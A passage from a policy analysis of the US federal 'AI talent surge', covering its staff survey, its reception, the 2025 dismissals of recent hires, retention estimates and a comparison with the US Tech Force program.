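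The last recommendation was for the task force itself to explore exchanging AI staff with other countries, perhaps through the tech talent programs and on projects related to the United Nations' development goals. The task force had less than nine months left when it wrote this. No resulting exchange is known.

### The staff survey

The task force also asked whether federal employees had what they needed to work on AI. It ran a "pulse survey", a short questionnaire meant to give a quick reading of opinion, and received answers from 161 people in 36 agencies:

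- Over half believed that their organization lacked the right positions to build, manage or procure AI.
- Over half had no access to generative AI tools at work, or did not know of any.
- About half lacked the data, software or computing power to build, test or audit AI.
- About half reported that there was no clear process for requesting these resources.

The trade site CIO Dive reported the first result as the view of around 50% of federal employees, which the survey can't support. The government has about 2.2 million employees, and the task force did not explain how it chose the people it contacted, how many of them replied or what jobs they did. Even a random sample of 161 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so "over half" could reflect the view of only a minority of the workforce.

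The choice of respondents could have caused a larger error, in either direction. People already working on AI would notice missing data and computing power sooner than their colleagues, but they would also be more likely to know which tools their agency had. Some of those who lacked computing power may not have needed any. The survey averaged four or five respondents per agency, too few to show which agencies were worst off. But dozens of employees in different parts of the government reported similar problems, which was a good reason for a proper study.

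None of the ten recommendations deals directly with data or computing power, although the task force wrote that new recruits would need both to be effective. It promised to work on the gaps with the council of chief AI officers and to use the survey answers when planning training. By November 2024, OPM had given introductory AI training to nearly 18,000 employees. Access to tools may also have improved. GAO reported that in June 2024, GSA gave chatbots, coding assistants and image generators priority in the government's security approval process for cloud services. That work came from a different part of Biden's order. The task force did not publish a second survey.

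## How was the report received, and what became of the people hired?

Trade reporters mostly repeated the April report's totals, and no detailed critique of it has surfaced. The sharpest warning about the talent surge came two months before the report. Former officials said that by April 2025 the Trump administration had pushed out most of the people hired in the surge. One of them estimated that about 10% were still in government, but the US Digital Corps' record suggests the share was higher. The administration has since recruited about 500 technologists through its own program, the US Tech Force.

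### The response in 2024

Most of the coverage appeared in publications for federal employees and contractors. Federal News Network, for example, reported the plan to hire 500 people alongside OPM's new guidance on AI jobs.

When the White House announced in July that the surge had passed 200 hires, Denise Zheng, chief AI officer at the government contractor Accenture Federal Services, told Government Executive that the numbers were "quite impressive". She noted that the government was competing with technology companies, drug companies and universities for the same scarce people. Zheng knew the market, but she was not a disinterested judge, because her company helps agencies adopt AI.

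Pat Tamburrino, a former chief human capital officer at the Defense Department, was less interested in the numbers. He thought the task force's real achievement was setting up quicker ways of hiring that agencies could keep using. Whether they could do so depended on the next president. In the platform they adopted that month, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order, apparently because of its requirements for AI developers, not its hiring provisions. Jennifer Anastasoff of the Tech to Gov coalition warned in the same article that repeal would still affect hiring, because it helps to have a president say that the work is important.

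The only official review came in September, when GAO found that agencies had fully implemented all 13 of the requirements it selected from the order. Seven of them concerned talent. GAO counted a requirement as fully implemented if the agency supplied evidence of having met it, and some requirements were easy to meet. OPM, for instance, had to review whether agencies needed more flexible hiring rules and consider allowing excepted service appointments. None of the 13 specified a number of hires, so an agency could comply fully and still be badly short of AI staff. GAO also chose requirements with clear deliverables and early deadlines, which favored tasks that officials could finish quickly.

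### The "talent blip" warning

Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, warned in a February 2024 email that the talent surge could become a "talent blip" if OPM did not complete the work it still owed Congress under the AI in Government Act of 2020. Ho, whose email was quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue* (2024), also praised what OPM had done since Biden's order, including its grant of direct hire authority.

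Ho was referring in particular to an occupational series, the official category that agencies use to classify similar jobs, and a workforce forecast. OPM had to create a series for AI or update an existing one. It also had to forecast how many AI employees each agency would have in two and five years, based on an estimate of how many it already had. The deadline for both had passed in July 2022. Ho didn't explain the connection to hiring in the published remarks, but an agency with no category for AI jobs and no forecast of its needs will struggle to budget for those jobs and refill them after a president's hiring push ends.

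At a House hearing that January, Rep. Nancy Mace also complained that OPM had neither identified gaps in AI talent nor created the job series, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. In March, Ho and O'Connell (2024) repeated the "blip" warning in the Washington Post, this time because fewer than 1% of people with doctorates in AI go into public service. That seriously limits the government's research expertise, but it matters less for the surge's totals, which covered many jobs that don't require a doctorate. All of these remarks came before the April report, so they are criticisms of the surge and of OPM, not of the report.

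OPM rejected part of the complaint. It had told GAO that a single AI series was "not conducive to individual agency needs and missions" and promised a guide to classifying AI jobs instead. By the time it published the guide in April 2024, OPM had found AI work in nearly 30 existing series. This supports its view that one new series would have fit poorly, although the law also allowed it to update an existing one.

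OPM also told Nextgov/FCW that it had finished the estimates and forecasts, though GAO had been unable to confirm this in December 2023. By May 2024 GAO accepted that OPM had finished them, but it kept its recommendation open because OPM had neither created nor updated a series.

A year later, OPM could not count how many of the technical recruits had stayed, because personnel records had no common label for AI jobs. Such a label would probably not have covered the lawyers and recruiters who were also in the surge's totals.

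### What recruits found on arrival

On August 22, 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held an invitation-only roundtable on the government as an employer of AI talent. *Government AI Hire, Use, Buy (HUB) Roundtable Series* (Hague, Oxenstierna and Oschinski, 2025) summarizes the discussion without naming the participants.

Many participants agreed that the crucial problem was the time it takes to hire people and get them started. They thought plenty of technologists wanted to work for the government, but many dropped out while they waited. If they were right, the large increases in applications that the task force reported showed progress in attracting applicants, which the government already did well. The task force pushed for faster hiring but published no figures on how long an AI hire took.

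Some participants also said that agencies brought people in to "do AI" without a defined project and then steered them into general information technology work, a problem the task force had barely touched. They wanted projects ready before recruits arrived, and leaders with time to plan them. Many chief AI officers held that role on top of another senior job. Participants also wanted agencies to explain how AI served their mission instead of checking off the tasks in Biden's order, which was roughly what GAO had measured.

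On retention, some participants noted that agencies hire technologists into the top grades of the pay scale to narrow the gap with private salaries, which leaves those recruits little room for promotion. Fellowship programs seemed to keep people longer, partly because fellows had a group of peers to turn to, and some participants recalled that nearly everyone in certain programs stayed beyond their first term. These are impressions from an anonymous group, with no data behind them. The impression about fellowships has some outside support, since GSA reported that 95% of the first Digital Corps class stayed in government after finishing in 2024.

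### The dismissals of early 2025

The surge's recruits were vulnerable to dismissal because they were new. Many of the permanent recruits were still on probation, which can last up to three years at some agencies, as Brookings notes. The surge began only about 15 months before the dismissals of February 2025, so nobody who entered government through it on an excepted appointment could have served the two years usually needed for comparable protection. Many of these appointments were also temporary, which made them easy for managers to cut.

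The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting operation that Elon Musk led for its first four months, promised to modernize federal technology and eliminate waste. Its cuts were not aimed at AI staff, but according to Bennett, it fired hundreds of recent technology hires while dismissing thousands of probationary and fixed-term employees across the government. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) similarly argues that an administration that wanted agencies to use more AI removed people who were working on it.

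DOGE also took over the US Digital Service and fired some of its employees. Musk eliminated 18F, a GSA office that helped agencies build digital services, including the Internal Revenue Service's free tax-filing program, Direct File. These cuts were serious losses of technical skill, but they probably affected few of the surge's recruits. The Digital Service had made very few of the surge's early hires, and the task force didn't list 18F as a hiring pathway.

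A third case concerned the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the US AI Safety Institute. In *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, Frazier (2025) argued that a plan to dismiss 497 probationary employees there jeopardized the surge. He compared the loss of "500 AI experts" with the 205 people who earned AI doctorates in 2022. That comparison is misleading, because the 497 were all of NIST's probationary staff and, as Frazier wrote, probably included people working on semiconductor manufacturing. The figure is also about twice the number of people the whole surge reportedly hired. Frazier was writing before NIST had carried out the plan.

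Frazier also considered that supporters of the layoffs might say removing staff with a cautious approach to AI would speed up progress. He replied that NIST carries out technical work for policies that others set, so cutting its staff would slow the administration's own plans. This reply is stronger for most of the surge's recruits than for the AI Safety Institute, which Biden's administration had created to reduce AI risks and whose agenda the new administration had rejected. Bennett reported that those recruits had used AI to cut Social Security waiting times, simplify tax filing and help veterans track their medical care, none of which depends on a view about AI regulation.

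### How many were left?

Several former officials told Bennett that the new administration had quickly pushed out most of the surge's recruits. The only number came from Angelica Quirarte, who had previously run Tech to Gov. Biden officials hired her in early 2024, and she said she helped bring in about 250 AI experts in less than a year. She estimated that about 10% of them were still in the federal government, which would be about 25 people.

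Quirarte was well placed to know many of the recruits, and she had planned to stay on under Trump, so she wasn't simply an opponent of the new administration. But she resigned after 23 days, around February 12, and TIME didn't publish her estimate until late April, so she must have relied at least partly on what former colleagues told her. The article doesn't list names or explain how she made the estimate, and the White House and OMB did not respond to TIME's questions. Later coverage adds no second source. Alms (2025) reported in December that the government had lost AI experts hired under Biden, using the TIME article as evidence.

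Quirarte's estimate of 10% may be too low. More than 40 of the Digital Corps' 2024 fellows were assigned to AI-related projects, and the number of graduates Kuang reported in 2026 suggests that nearly the whole class kept their posts throughout 2025. If so, this program alone accounted for over 40 of the surge's recruits still in government in April 2025, or about 16% of 250. Quirarte may have left the fellows out of her estimate, or may not have known how many remained.

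The fellows' experience doesn't show what happened elsewhere, because agencies made most of the early hires themselves and nobody has published retention figures for them. The claim of "most" could therefore be right even if "90%" is wrong. In April 2026 Brookings still could not say how much of the new AI talent the government had lost simply because recent hires were easier to remove.

Some of those who left would have gone anyway. The 21 Presidential Innovation Fellows in the April count had one-year terms due to end around the spring of 2025. Other recruits may have resigned, as Quirarte did, or moved to better-paid jobs. The surge's recruits were also a small share of the technology employees who left the government. Nearly 20,000 left their federal jobs in 2025, according to OPM data cited by Nextgov, which is about 80 times the number the surge had hired in its first year.

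Deirdre Mulligan, who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told Bennett that many people would now "think twice" about working for the government. Other former officials expected agencies to spend more on outside companies. Both effects are hard to measure. Brookings looked at the AI applications in full use in 2025 whose origins agencies disclosed, and found that contractors had helped develop 72% of them. This figure does not show whether the dismissals increased contractors' share.

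### The US Tech Force

The Trump administration still wanted agencies to hire AI staff. On April 3, 2025, less than two months after the mass dismissals began, OMB director Russell Vought told them to recruit people with experience in "designing, deploying, and scaling AI systems". This group was narrower than Biden's AI and AI-enabling roles and did not clearly include lawyers or sociologists.

In December, OPM (2025) announced a central program, the US Tech Force, along with several smaller schemes, including fellowships in data science and project management. The Tech Force recruits people in software engineering, cybersecurity and data as well as AI. OPM director Scott Kupor presented it partly as a way to fix the government's shortage of young staff, since only 7% of federal employees are under 30.

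| | AI talent surge | US Tech Force |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Mostly by individual agencies, with help from OPM and the tech talent programs | OPM recruits and tests candidates; agencies choose, hire and pay them |
| Recruits | AI and AI-enabling staff at any career stage | Mainly early-career technologists, with some experienced managers |
| Length of job | Permanent, or temporary for up to four years | One to two years |
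| Target | 500 more hires by September 2025 | About 1,000 in the first group |
| Reported result | Over 250 hires after 12 months | About 500 people at work after 11 months |

The Tech Force is more centralized than the surge was. OPM tried shared recruitment for data scientists during the surge, and it is now the main method. Agencies choose from OPM's shared lists of candidates, according to CDO Magazine. Private companies also have a larger role. About 30 of them, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, agreed to help with training, nominate their own employees or consider hiring fellows afterward, according to LawAI. Nominees are expected to take unpaid leave or resign, though they may be able to keep stock awards that have not yet paid out. Ethics officials may have to examine such cases individually.

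LawAI identified a weakness in how the Tech Force divides work between OPM and the agencies. In the Digital Corps, GSA formally employed the fellows and matched them with agencies. The Tech Force looks more like the Presidential Management Fellows program, in which OPM chose finalists and agencies decided whether to hire them. In the ten years before that program ended in 2025, on average half of the finalists did not get a federal job. Hiring was slow, and agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they took. Agencies also pay Tech Force fellows from their own budgets, and security clearances typically take two to six months. LawAI recommended dedicated funding from Congress, temporary clearances and a system for matching candidates to agencies.

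Progress was slow at first. OPM had hired roughly 200 people by May 2026, but only 10 had started work, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). About 60 had started by June. On November 17, Kupor said the program had "just about 500 engineers", half the goal for its first group, which OPM had hoped to have in place by September. *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) gives the same figure. Kupor said the program was "going really well", and an OPM spokesperson told FedScoop that it would reach its goal.

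Officials at other agencies described familiar obstacles. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said it still took a long time to get new recruits started. Pete Waterman, who runs GSA's security approval program for cloud services, wrote in a post that the preference for military veterans had made Tech Force hiring difficult. GSA temporarily put him on leave over the post.

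Published figures suggest that the Tech Force has brought in about twice as many people as the surge did in a similar period. The gap may be wider, because Kupor counted people who had started work, whereas agencies in the surge may have counted accepted offers. The figures from May show how much that difference can matter. But the Tech Force total covers technologists in general, and OPM has not said how many work on AI.

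It is also less clear how many will stay. Brookings argues that short-term recruits are useful but can't replace permanent staff, partly because colleagues who dislike a new system can wait for them to leave. Fellows who serve two years or less will leave at about the time most excepted service employees gain protection from dismissal, so a future administration could remove them as easily as this one removed the surge's recruits. LawAI suggested that Trump let fellows who complete the program move into permanent jobs without competing against the public. The House bill that Newhouse described has a similar aim, but the first fellows won't finish two-year terms until 2028.
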